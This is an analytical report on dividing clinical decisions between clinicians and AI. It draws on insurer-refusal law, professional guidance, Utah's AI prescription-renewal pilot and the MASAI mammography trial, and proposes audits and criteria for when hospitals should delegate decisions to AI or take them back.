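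Agreement rates and appeal results are weak evidence of whether a physician reads the AI's drafts carefully. If she agreed with 99% of them, she may have been signing blindly, or the drafts may have been good. If many refusals are overturned on appeal, the decisions were bad, but she may still have read the drafts carefully. A more direct test would be to add a few drafts with obvious faults to her queue, such as a letter that gives the wrong diagnosis, and count how many she signs. The insurer would have to stop those letters before they reached anyone.

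The law reserves refusals for the clinician, but the AI chooses which patients she considers refusing. It approves the clear requests itself and sends her only the cases it proposes to refuse. If most of those proposals are sound, hundreds of them give her reason to trust the next one, which makes her less likely to read it carefully.

Requiring a clinician to sign refusals still has some value. It stops an insurer from issuing them with no clinician involved, and it tells the patient's doctor whom to call. It may also make the clinician more careful, because her name is on the decision. But signing takes the same few seconds whether or not she has read the file, and if an insurer pays reviewers to get through more files, they will tend to sign without reading each one properly.

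### Whether any law requires the clinician to go first

California's SB 1120 requires judgement, but that judgement doesn't have to be independent of the AI's. Suppose the insurer hires more physicians and each spends five minutes on every file, with the AI's draft refusal on the screen. They read the history, find the draft persuasive and sign it. They have fully met the law's requirement, but some of them have still accepted wrong refusals that they would have rejected if they had seen the file without the draft.

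None of the six sets of rules requires clinicians to record an impression before seeing AI output. California's list of what they must consider doesn't include the AI's recommendation, but they can still read it first. China's ban on using AI-generated prescriptions comes closest, because doctors have to write their own, though they may already have read an AI's suggested diagnosis. The EU's rule on identifying people requires its two checks after the system has produced a match.

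Lawmakers have been right not to require doctors to make their own diagnosis before consulting a strong language model. Everett's trial suggests that such a requirement could make some diagnoses worse.

The case for making reviewers enter a decision before they see the AI's draft is stronger at an insurer. A reviewer would have to open the file or guess, and frequent changes after she saw the AI's answer would reveal guessing. The rule would slow reviews, but the law is meant to stop reviewers from saving time by not reading files. An insurer also usually saves money when its reviewer accepts a wrong refusal, whereas a doctor gains nothing from accepting a wrong diagnosis.

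To avoid slowing down every review, a law could require reviewers to decide a random sample of requests, say one in 20, without any AI output. The insurer would then report how often reviewers refused requests with and without the AI. If they refused 10% on their own and 16% of similar requests with the AI, the software would be adding six refusals per 100 requests. Independent physicians could read some of the files to check whether the extra refusals were justified. California already requires insurers to review the performance and outcomes of their AI tools periodically, so its regulators could start by asking for these figures.

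## How professional bodies and hospitals decide what clinicians keep

Few laws name individual clinical decisions, so professional rules and hospital policies mostly settle who decides to discharge a patient, call a surgeon or repeat a blood test. Many professional bodies say only that the final decision is the clinician's. A hospital setting up AI software needs more specific rules, such as whether an alarm may sound before a doctor has checked it, and whether the doctor should see the AI's opinion before forming her own.

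### Statements that leave the details open

The World Medical Association (WMA) is a federation of national doctors' associations. Its current statement, WMA (2025), which replaced WMA (2019), gives physicians final responsibility for diagnosis, for therapy and for judging whether a treatment is warranted. Under its "physician-in-the-loop" principle, a licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care.

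Taken literally, this would rule out many uses of AI. A sepsis alert affects a patient's care as soon as a nurse acts on it, and Penda's clinical officers, who aren't physicians, would need a doctor to review each of AI Consult's comments. But the WMA also accepts that AI may perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently as long as people remain accountable. It doesn't list those tasks, so a hospital could cite the WMA to either forbid or allow an automatic alert.

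NHS guidance in England required a healthcare professional, not necessarily a doctor, to make the final decision (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*). Under the same guidance, that professional might be legally accountable for a decision they had made with AI support.

HIQA, which sets standards for health and social care in Ireland, published the country's first national guidance on AI in July 2026. HIQA organised it around the principles of accountability, human rights, safety and wellbeing, and responsiveness, and included examples of how staff can uphold each one. It treats accountability as the foundation and wants each service to make clear who is accountable. Hospitals still have to decide who that is for each tool.

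The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists, published an ethics paper on AI in late August 2026. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) explains that the ACP wants doctors to protect their relationship with patients, keep their independent judgement and stay competent without the software. RheumNow notes that these are guideposts "rather than technology-specific rules". According to epocrates, the ACP considers local governance essential because the FDA still reviews few AI-enabled devices in any depth. The ACP therefore leaves the specific rules largely to hospitals and other health organisations.

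### Rules that name a decision

Margaret Lozovatsky of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' association, said, "Clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians" (Justice, 2025, *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*). The AMA's written policy is more specific, and *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (Gold, 2026) reproduces it alongside Gold's own proposal.

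If an automated system recommends that a health insurer refuse or limit care, one rule requires a physician to review the case before the insurer decides, both initially and on appeal. The reviewer must be licensed in the patient's state and work in the specialty that normally treats the condition. The treating doctor must also have a chance to discuss the case with the reviewer before any refusal. Another rule bars AI from creating records or messages on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and final review.

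The AMA requires "specified qualified human intervention points" for clinical decisions. The qualified human must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. The AMA leaves others to specify the intervention points, and thinks specialty societies are best placed to set standards for their own fields.

This definition has consequences the AMA may not have intended. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs wouldn't qualify to oversee software that reads them, although such software is most useful where no eye specialist is available. A specialist who lost the skill through disuse would also stop qualifying, but the policy includes no test that would detect the loss.

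The AMA also wants physicians to use their judgement earlier in a patient's care as the potential for harm rises. This concerns when a physician should "interpret or act on an AI recommendation", so she can look at the recommendation before forming her own impression, provided she does so early enough.

Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that delegates at the AMA's 2026 annual meeting want laws to bar AI that acts with little or no supervision from diagnosing, prescribing or managing care unless the treating physician directs it. They also asked the AMA to study how regulators might license AI to perform clinical functions, so they evidently think some of it may eventually work without a doctor's approval each time.

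The Texas Medical Association, whose proposal led to the AMA's vote, opposes any use of AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing, according to Pierce in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. This statement is clearer than most of the others, but it makes no allowance for how well a particular AI performs.

### What only the patient or the bedside can supply

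Professional bodies argue that clinicians should keep certain decisions, partly because some choices depend on the patient's values or on facts that nobody has entered into a computer. Lawton and colleagues describe software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes based on his electronic record. If his doctor learns that he drives a lorry for a living, she could reasonably choose another treatment, because a sudden drop in blood sugar at work could kill him and others.

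This is a good argument for talking to the patient but a weaker one for the doctor's authority, because the values are the patient's, and a doctor who doesn't ask about them has no more information than the software. An AI can also take facts such as the patient's job into account once someone has recorded them. So this premise supports keeping a clinician wherever somebody has to examine the patient or find out what he wants, but it doesn't give the clinician a special claim to decisions that depend only on data the AI already has.

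### The liability sink

Another premise is that whoever is accountable for a decision must control it. However, having the final say gives a clinician much less control than it appears to. Lawton and colleagues argue that she risks becoming a "liability sink", taking the blame for the AI's advice. She can accept or reject an AI's recommendation to start insulin, but she may not know that the system is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Seeing its advice may also make her doubt her own correct assessment.

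Under the law in England, the clinician is the easiest person for a patient to sue. Lawton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a patient who claims against the software company has to prove that the product was defective, which is expensive and difficult when the software is opaque. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The clinician's employer normally pays, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault.

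The consultant Clare Harney told an Irish health conference in February 2026 that "AI comes with a disclaimer; our clinicians do not." *AI in healthcare* (O'Shea, 2026) also quotes her as telling clinicians to trust themselves. That advice doesn't help a doctor who can't tell whether her own judgement or the AI's is right.

Having clinicians record their own impression first doesn't solve the problem either. Lawton and colleagues observe that a clinician who decides first and then checks with the AI avoids the dilemma only when the two agree. If they disagree, she still has to choose between her own judgement and advice she can't fully assess, and her first impression is now on record. A lawyer could use that record against her if she abandons a correct answer, or cite the AI's advice if she keeps a wrong one.

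Lawton and colleagues would change the AI's role. In one alternative, the AI predicts what would happen under each option, such as the patient's later blood test results or his risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, but doesn't recommend one. The patient and doctor then discuss the options. In a more ambitious version, the AI also talks to the patient, asks about his worries and explains its advice to the doctor, much as a colleague from another specialty would.

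Both designs would give clinicians back more of the work they are good at, but neither clearly protects them from over-reliance. A doctor can anchor on a predicted risk, as Rosbach's pathologists did on the AI's estimates. An AI that talks to the patient first may also influence what the patient tells the doctor. Lawton and colleagues proposed these designs but didn't test them.

The other solution is to move some of the liability. The AMA wants developers of autonomous AI to accept responsibility for its failures. It also wants any organisation that requires doctors to use a tool to bear all the liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing the tool's risks. The WMA would share liability in proportion to each party's role, but it also tells physicians that final responsibility always lies with them. These positions make little sense together unless "final" means something less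 than "sole", and the WMA doesn't explain how they fit.

### Whether the pair beats the AI

The third premise is that clinicians catch the AI's mistakes. AHRQ warns that this "does not always hold true", and the experiments with Dratsch's radiologists and Qazi's trained physicians bear it out. Doctors can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. If the aim is accuracy, a clinician should have the final say only when the AI errors she stops outnumber the correct answers she rejects:

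P(doctor right, AI wrong) × (1 − misleading rate) > P(doctor wrong, AI right) × (1 − correction rate)

The hypothetical doctor who is right in about 84% of cases with an AI that is right in 90% fails this test. She stops an AI error in 5% of all cases but rejects a correct AI answer in 11.25%. Even if she always kept her own correct answers, she would have to accept more than two thirds of the AI's corrections for the pair to do better than the AI alone.

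The main objection to retained decisions appears in an August 2026 JAMA article by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse.

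Medical Economics compares medicine with chess, in which teams of people and computers had fallen behind computers alone by 2017. The comparison is limited, because a chess program has complete information about the board and both players want to win. A medical AI may have no record that the patient has stopped taking his tablets, or that he would rather risk an early death than spend his last months in hospital. Medical Economics also notes that most of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated exam scenarios, as proponents acknowledge.

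These replies work for decisions that depend on missing facts or on values, but not for a narrow task where the AI has all the relevant data and a hospital has shown, on its own patients, that the AI does better alone. If the hospital keeps a clinician in charge of such a task, some patients will get a wrong decision they would otherwise have avoided, so it should have another reason, such as maintaining a skill that clinicians will need in the next outage. The hospital could also let the clinician override the AI only when she can name a fact or preference it lacked. She might then reject fewer correct answers, but she also couldn't act on a justified suspicion that she couldn't yet explain.

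### Criteria for keeping a decision

A hospital can turn each of these arguments into a question about the decision. The first is whether the decision depends on the patient's values. If it does, the patient should make it with someone who can explain the options and listen, even if the AI has a high accuracy score.

The hospital should then ask what information the AI lacks. A nurse can enter a missing blood pressure reading, but a clinician will usually have to supply and weigh information such as how ill the patient looks or whether his daughter can stay with him tonight.

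The severity of a mistake and whether it can be undone both matter, but they don't automatically favour the clinician. If a wrong decision could kill, the patient needs whoever is less likely to make one, and that could be the AI. Greater severity does justify requiring stronger evidence before a hospital delegates the decision. Delegating the decision to order a blood test needs little evidence, because an unnecessary test only gives the patient a sore arm.

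A clinician also needs time to check the AI's advice, or her approval adds little. Public defibrillators are already designed on this principle. They analyse the heart's rhythm and control whether a shock can be given, because a bystander has neither the time nor the training to check.

For each decision, the hospital needs to know how often the clinician alone, the AI alone, and the two together get it right. Many hospitals will have only the figures the AI's maker has published. Until a hospital has its own, it has good reason to keep the clinician in charge of any serious decision.

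Finally, the hospital has to consider whether clinicians will need the skill when the AI fails. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, who said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and that part of his job is working out which skills to retain. Tanner also quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, who used to worry that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic operations couldn't fall back on open surgery, but said that they can now deal with many complications without it. Because the skills clinicians need as a fallback can change, hospitals need to review their lists of protected skills regularly.

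### One admission, nine decisions

An invented case shows how these criteria can divide the work. A 79-year-old man with a weak heart comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital has an AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), a risk score for heart attacks and a strong language model. The assignments in the table are the author's own. A hospital with different software could reasonably change several of them.

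| Decision | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging an abnormal ECG for immediate reading | Delegated | Minutes matter, and a false alarm costs a doctor one look |
| Repeating a blood test for heart damage on schedule | Delegated | The timetable is fixed, and an extra test does little harm |
| Listing possible diagnoses | AI-first, but AI-second for trainees | A strong model may add what the doctor missed, while trainees need the practice |
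| Calling the team that opens blocked heart arteries | AI-first | There is little time, and the flag has already revealed the AI's reading |
| Prescribing | AI-second | She has to write the order anyway, and the AI can then check it for allergies and interactions |
| Drafting the note | AI-first, except her assessment | She can quickly correct an account of what she has just heard |
| Discharging him | AI-second | A mistake could be fatal, his home matters, and there is time to check |
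| Obtaining his consent to a procedure | No AI | He decides, and someone has to judge whether he has understood |
| Agreeing whether to attempt resuscitation | No AI | The choice is irreversible and depends on what he would accept |

The ECG flag shows how one delegated decision affects the next. Once the alarm has sounded, the doctor knows the AI's reading and can't form an independent impression of the tracing. The hospital accepts this because delay is dangerous. The doctor still has to look for reasons not to proceed, such as signs of a torn aorta, because the blood thinners used for a blocked artery could kill a patient who has one. The hospital also has to make sure someone promptly reads the ECGs the AI doesn't flag. Otherwise it has also delegated the decision that a tracing is normal, which is far riskier than delegating the alarm.

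AHRQ suggests that clinicians who leave their notes to software may remember less about their patients, because people remember information better when they have produced it themselves (the "generation effect"). That is the reason for having doctors write their own assessments. The AI can draft the history, which takes longer to write and is easier to check.

The discharge decision is the hardest to assign. Everett's trial is some evidence against having the doctor decide before seeing the AI's advice, but the AI in that trial offered a list of diagnoses and next steps. A risk score is a single number that the doctor could easily anchor on, and it probably leaves out that the patient lives alone on the third floor. If the hospital's own results showed that doctors missed fewer heart attacks when they saw the score first, the hospital should switch to that order.

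Some patients will want to know their odds before deciding about resuscitation, and an AI might estimate them better than a doctor can. If the AI's estimates have been well tested, a hospital could let the doctor bring them into the conversation, as in the first alternative from Lawton and colleagues. The doctor should first ask what the patient hopes for and fears, because hearing a survival figure of 8% can end the discussion before the patient has said what kind of survival they would want.

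The patient can also change where a decision falls in the table. The WMA wants people to be able to refuse AI and ask for a human-only assessment where feasible. If this man refused the risk score, the clinician would decide on his discharge without AI.

### How a hospital could audit the list

The World Medical Association recommends tracking how AI recommendations compare with clinicians' final decisions. For discharge decisions, the software could record the doctor's decision before showing her the AI's risk score, then record any change. Suppose in one year, doctors switched from admission to discharge for 120 patients after seeing a low score, and six of those patients had a heart attack within 30 days. Reviewers could read those six files first, because the doctors' original decisions to admit may have been right.

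The hospital will find it harder to count the times AI advice misled doctors into admitting a patient than the times it misled them into discharging one. If a doctor admits a patient because of a high score and the patient comes to no harm, he might have been equally safe at home, or the treatment might have saved him. Where doctors normally see the AI's answer first, the hospital can hide it in a small random sample of low-risk cases until the doctor has recorded her own.

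Override rates, or how often clinicians reject the AI's recommendation, are easier to collect but less informative unless they are compared with the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 8% of cases and clinicians override it in 3%, they are accepting a wrong recommendation in at least 5% of cases, even if every override is correct. If they override it in 20% of cases, they are rejecting a correct recommendation in at least 12%.

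Seeded test cases measure the misleading rate more directly. The hospital takes old cases with known answers, gives some of them a wrong AI recommendation and asks doctors to decide. It has to keep the cases out of live care and, as in teaching, mix in plenty of correct recommendations. It also needs a lot of cases. If doctors are right at first in 30 cases and abandon the correct answer in 12 of them after seeing wrong advice, the misleading rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from about 25% to 58%. With 200 such cases, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Few doctors will complete 200, so the hospital would normally have to pool a department's results.

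Pooling also makes the audit fairer to clinicians. The WMA would forbid hospitals to repurpose data about individual clinicians to penalise them, and would let hospitals use it for quality improvement only with the clinicians' agreement. Doctors who fear that their first impressions will end up in a disciplinary file have good reason to enter something vague, which would ruin the measurement. Penda's experience with ranking its clinicians suggests that individual feedback can help, but under the WMA's rules the clinicians would have to agree to it.

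Gold proposed in April 2026 that hospital doctors meet every week, fortnight or month to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. About two thirds of US physicians used AI tools in 2024, according to Justice, so many hospitals would soon be reviewing most of their patients. Doctors would learn more per hour from the cases where clinician and AI disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed, because an error that both made would appear only in that sample.

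Some health organisations already do parts of this. Penda's software keeps clinicians' first entries and tracks what they do after a red alert. At Banner Health in Arizona, every AI tool must pass a set of checks before trainees may use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement.

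A check before first use can't cover later versions of the software. The AMA wants auditors to re-examine insurers' AI tools at least once a year, and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially. Hospitals could rerun their seeded cases on the same occasions.

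## Decisions already handed to AI: prescription renewals and screening triage

Utah has an agreement under which an AI may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. In Sweden, the MASAI trial let an AI decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The two projects set different limits on the AI's authority and collected very different evidence on whether that authority was safe.

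### The legal route in Utah

When a prescription runs out, a licensed prescriber normally has to renew it. Doctronic, a New York company with a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. A 2024 state law, SB 149, had created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular rules for one company while the state studies the results.

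The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months, with one possible extension, Utah's licensing division won't treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice or discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Unlike California's law on insurers, the agreement allows a decision to carry the name of a clinician who hasn't considered it.

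The agreement doesn't waive federal law. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some experts think Doctronic needs the FDA's permission, and that the company's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought it. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the FDA told Politico the matter was outside its purview. It isn't clear that the federal exemption for decision-support software would apply to an AI that decides by itself.

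### What the AI may renew

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines, then asks her about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had. It can renew the same medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new one or change the dose. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the software must pass it to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

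The agreement lists 192 medicines, including antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs for blood pressure and diabetes. The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026).

The last exclusion is not strict. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the list even though, according to the memorandum, kidney tests are relevant to it. Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidney function has worsened since. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a requirement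 could exclude some of them.

The office also argued that other ways of renewing a prescription rely on no better information. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, and busy clinics often approve renewals with little review. But the office conceded in its memorandum that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know her, and that up-to-date records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

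### When physicians stop checking first

| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The renewal decision is delegated to the AI only in phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after its January 2026 launch. The article also describes phase 2 as a check on 10% of cases, which would be much weaker than the review of every renewal that the signed agreement sets out.

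The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

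The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. The reply gave a good reason not to stop phase 1, but the board mainly objected to renewals without a physician. The state promised only that the AI would have to show "consistent safety" before moving past phase 1.

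### What 91% agreement means

In the first five months, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
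|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought the AI overcautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare also reports that either the first physician or a second one considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. Second physicians reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so their reviews could only raise the figure. They might have questioned some of the approved renewals if they had reviewed those too. Still, doctors disagree with each other about renewals, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, puts their agreement with the AI at about the same level as their agreement with each other.

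A more serious weakness is that the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement, and relied on information the AI had gathered. If it hadn't asked about dizziness, they couldn't know that the patient kept falling. They were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review. Automation bias could have inflated the 91%, which matters because a high figure would justify removing the physicians.

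In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) also raised concerns about automation bias and argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies refills, and it opposes autonomous renewals until such evidence exists. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, has warned of serious risks when AI works without a physician's input.

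After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the office had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Benefit matters because people who run out of tablets can come to harm while waiting for an appointment.

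### Who pays for a wrong renewal

The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Its slides for the board later listed updated liability terms.

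Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. This comes close to meeting the AMA's demand that developers of autonomous AI accept responsibility for its failures. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts haven't yet decided whether such a company is as responsible as a prescribing doctor.

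### Utah's next pilots

Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that they hope to add injectable drugs and can "tune" the AI to approve more of the cases it now escalates. Either change would make the 91% figure out of date, because it applies to the current, more cautious version.

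In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions, but only for eight acne treatments applied to the skin. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. This time, the company met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

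Another new pilot, run by August AI, covers refills. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI's software must screen for suicidal thoughts as well as drug interactions. According to HealthDay, the company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight. That is a better safeguard than a patient count, because a pilot can reach its 250th patient even if earlier patients fared badly.

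### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

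The AI decided only how many radiologists would read each mammogram. At least one always did, and the AI couldn't clear a woman or call her back for more tests. Radiologists could see the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas while they read, so the trial didn't protect them from the anchoring found in other mammography experiments.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

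| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group met their standard.

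Interval cancers are the right test of this delegation. If the AI overlooks a tumour and gives the mammogram a low score, the woman loses her second reader, and her only reader sees the low score, which weakens that reader's check too. If this had happened often enough to outweigh the benefits, interval cancers should have increased.

The extra detections are harder to interpret. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The 76 included 23 in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and don't always become dangerous.

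The trial also tested the triage together with the AI's marks and scores, and no group had the triage without the marks. The saving in work came from dropping the second reader, but the extra cancers found were probably due more to the marks and scores, so a clinic that adopted only the triage couldn't count on the same results. The trial doesn't show that an AI could safely read low-scoring mammograms by itself. It used one AI system in one country, so a programme with different software or less experienced radiologists would need its own evidence.

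### Dividing the cases

In *Beyond Assistance* (*Radiology*, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose going further than MASAI. They argue that radiologists often gain less from AI than they should, because they follow some of its bad advice and reject some of its good advice. They would give AI and radiologists separate roles. In one version, the AI prepares the background and the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI then drafts the report. In a third, the AI handles some cases alone and radiologists handle others.

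Letting the AI handle a case alone removes the risk that it will mislead a clinician, but also removes her chance to correct its mistakes. An invented example shows when this is worthwhile. Of 1,000 scans, 600 are clear and 400 are hard. The AI is right on 98% of the clear scans and 70% of the hard ones, and the radiologist is right on 95% and 85%. When both judge a scan, the misleading rate is 1/3 and the correction rate is 1/2, as before, and her errors are independent of the AI's within each group.

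| | Clear scans right | Hard scans right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 570 | 340 | 910 |
| AI alone | 588 | 280 | 868 |
| Both on every scan | 581 | 327 | 908 |
| AI on clear scans, radiologist on hard ones | 588 | 340 | 928 |

Dividing the scans works best here because the AI is better at the clear scans and the radiologist is better at the hard ones. If she reviewed the AI's answers on the clear scans, she would catch about 8 of its 12 errors but reject about 15 correct answers. On the hard scans, its advice would mislead her more often than it corrected her. If the AI were right on 85% of the hard scans instead of 70%, joint reading would score 929, about the same as dividing the scans.

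The example assumes that somebody can tell clear scans from hard ones before anyone reads them. In practice, the AI usually does the sorting, and it is also likely to misread a scan that it wrongly classes as clear. Once Utah's pilot reaches phase 3, Doctronic's AI will sort renewal requests this way, and physicians will see the ones it escalates plus a small sample of the rest. A hospital that divides its cases therefore has to test the sorting as well as the answers.

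### Evidence for handing a decision over

The MASAI trial compared women's outcomes under the new and old arrangements, using a passing threshold set in advance. Utah's agreement lists benchmarks, including agreement and escalation rates, but sets no required value for any of them. Before phase 2, the state could set a maximum rate of unsafe renewals for each group of drugs, with a lower limit where a mistake could kill.

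To measure that rate, independent physicians would judge a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's recommendation. For some patients, they would also take the history themselves and look up recent test results. This would show what the AI had failed to ask, which a review of its notes can't show.

The sample would have to be large. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 83. If they found none among 1,250, it could still be as high as about one in 400. That may be good enough for common, low-risk medicines, especially if patients would otherwise go without, but it probably isn't for a blood thinner.

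Even a large review would measure only physicians' opinions of the renewals. To measure the effect on patients, Utah could randomly assign people who request a renewal to the AI or to the usual route, then compare hospital visits, abnormal blood tests and days without medicine. The trial would also measure any benefit from quicker renewals, which the state expects but hasn't yet shown.

### Evidence for taking it back

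Utah has already narrowed the list. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. The state's slides mention one removed drug, while HealthDay reports two. The memorandum also proposed stricter conditions for several other drugs. For the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding before each refill, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days. No reported injury prompted these changes, but acting on a plausible danger makes sense when the harm could be fatal.

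The state would depend on the monthly checks in phase 3 to catch less obvious dangers, and those checks could easily miss them. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are unsafe. A 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten unsafe renewals. Reviewers would do better to check more renewals of the riskier drugs and to look for patients who went to hospital soon after a renewal.

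Physicians should also take back renewal decisions when the software is updated, at least until the new version has passed the same tests as the old one. They should do the same if the mix of patients using it clearly changes, or if the rate of unsafe renewals exceeds the limit set at the start.

In screening, interval cancers can take two years to appear, which is too late to give early warning of a problem. A clinic could have two radiologists read a random sample of low-scoring mammograms and count the cancers that only the second one finds. It could also watch for a sudden change in the share of mammograms that score 10, which might mean an update or a new X-ray machine had distorted the scores.

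Taking a decision back from AI also requires people who can make it. A screening programme that used MASAI's results to cut its radiologists' hours by 44% couldn't return to double reading immediately if its AI failed. It would have to keep some of the saved hours in reserve, or accept that women would wait longer for their results.
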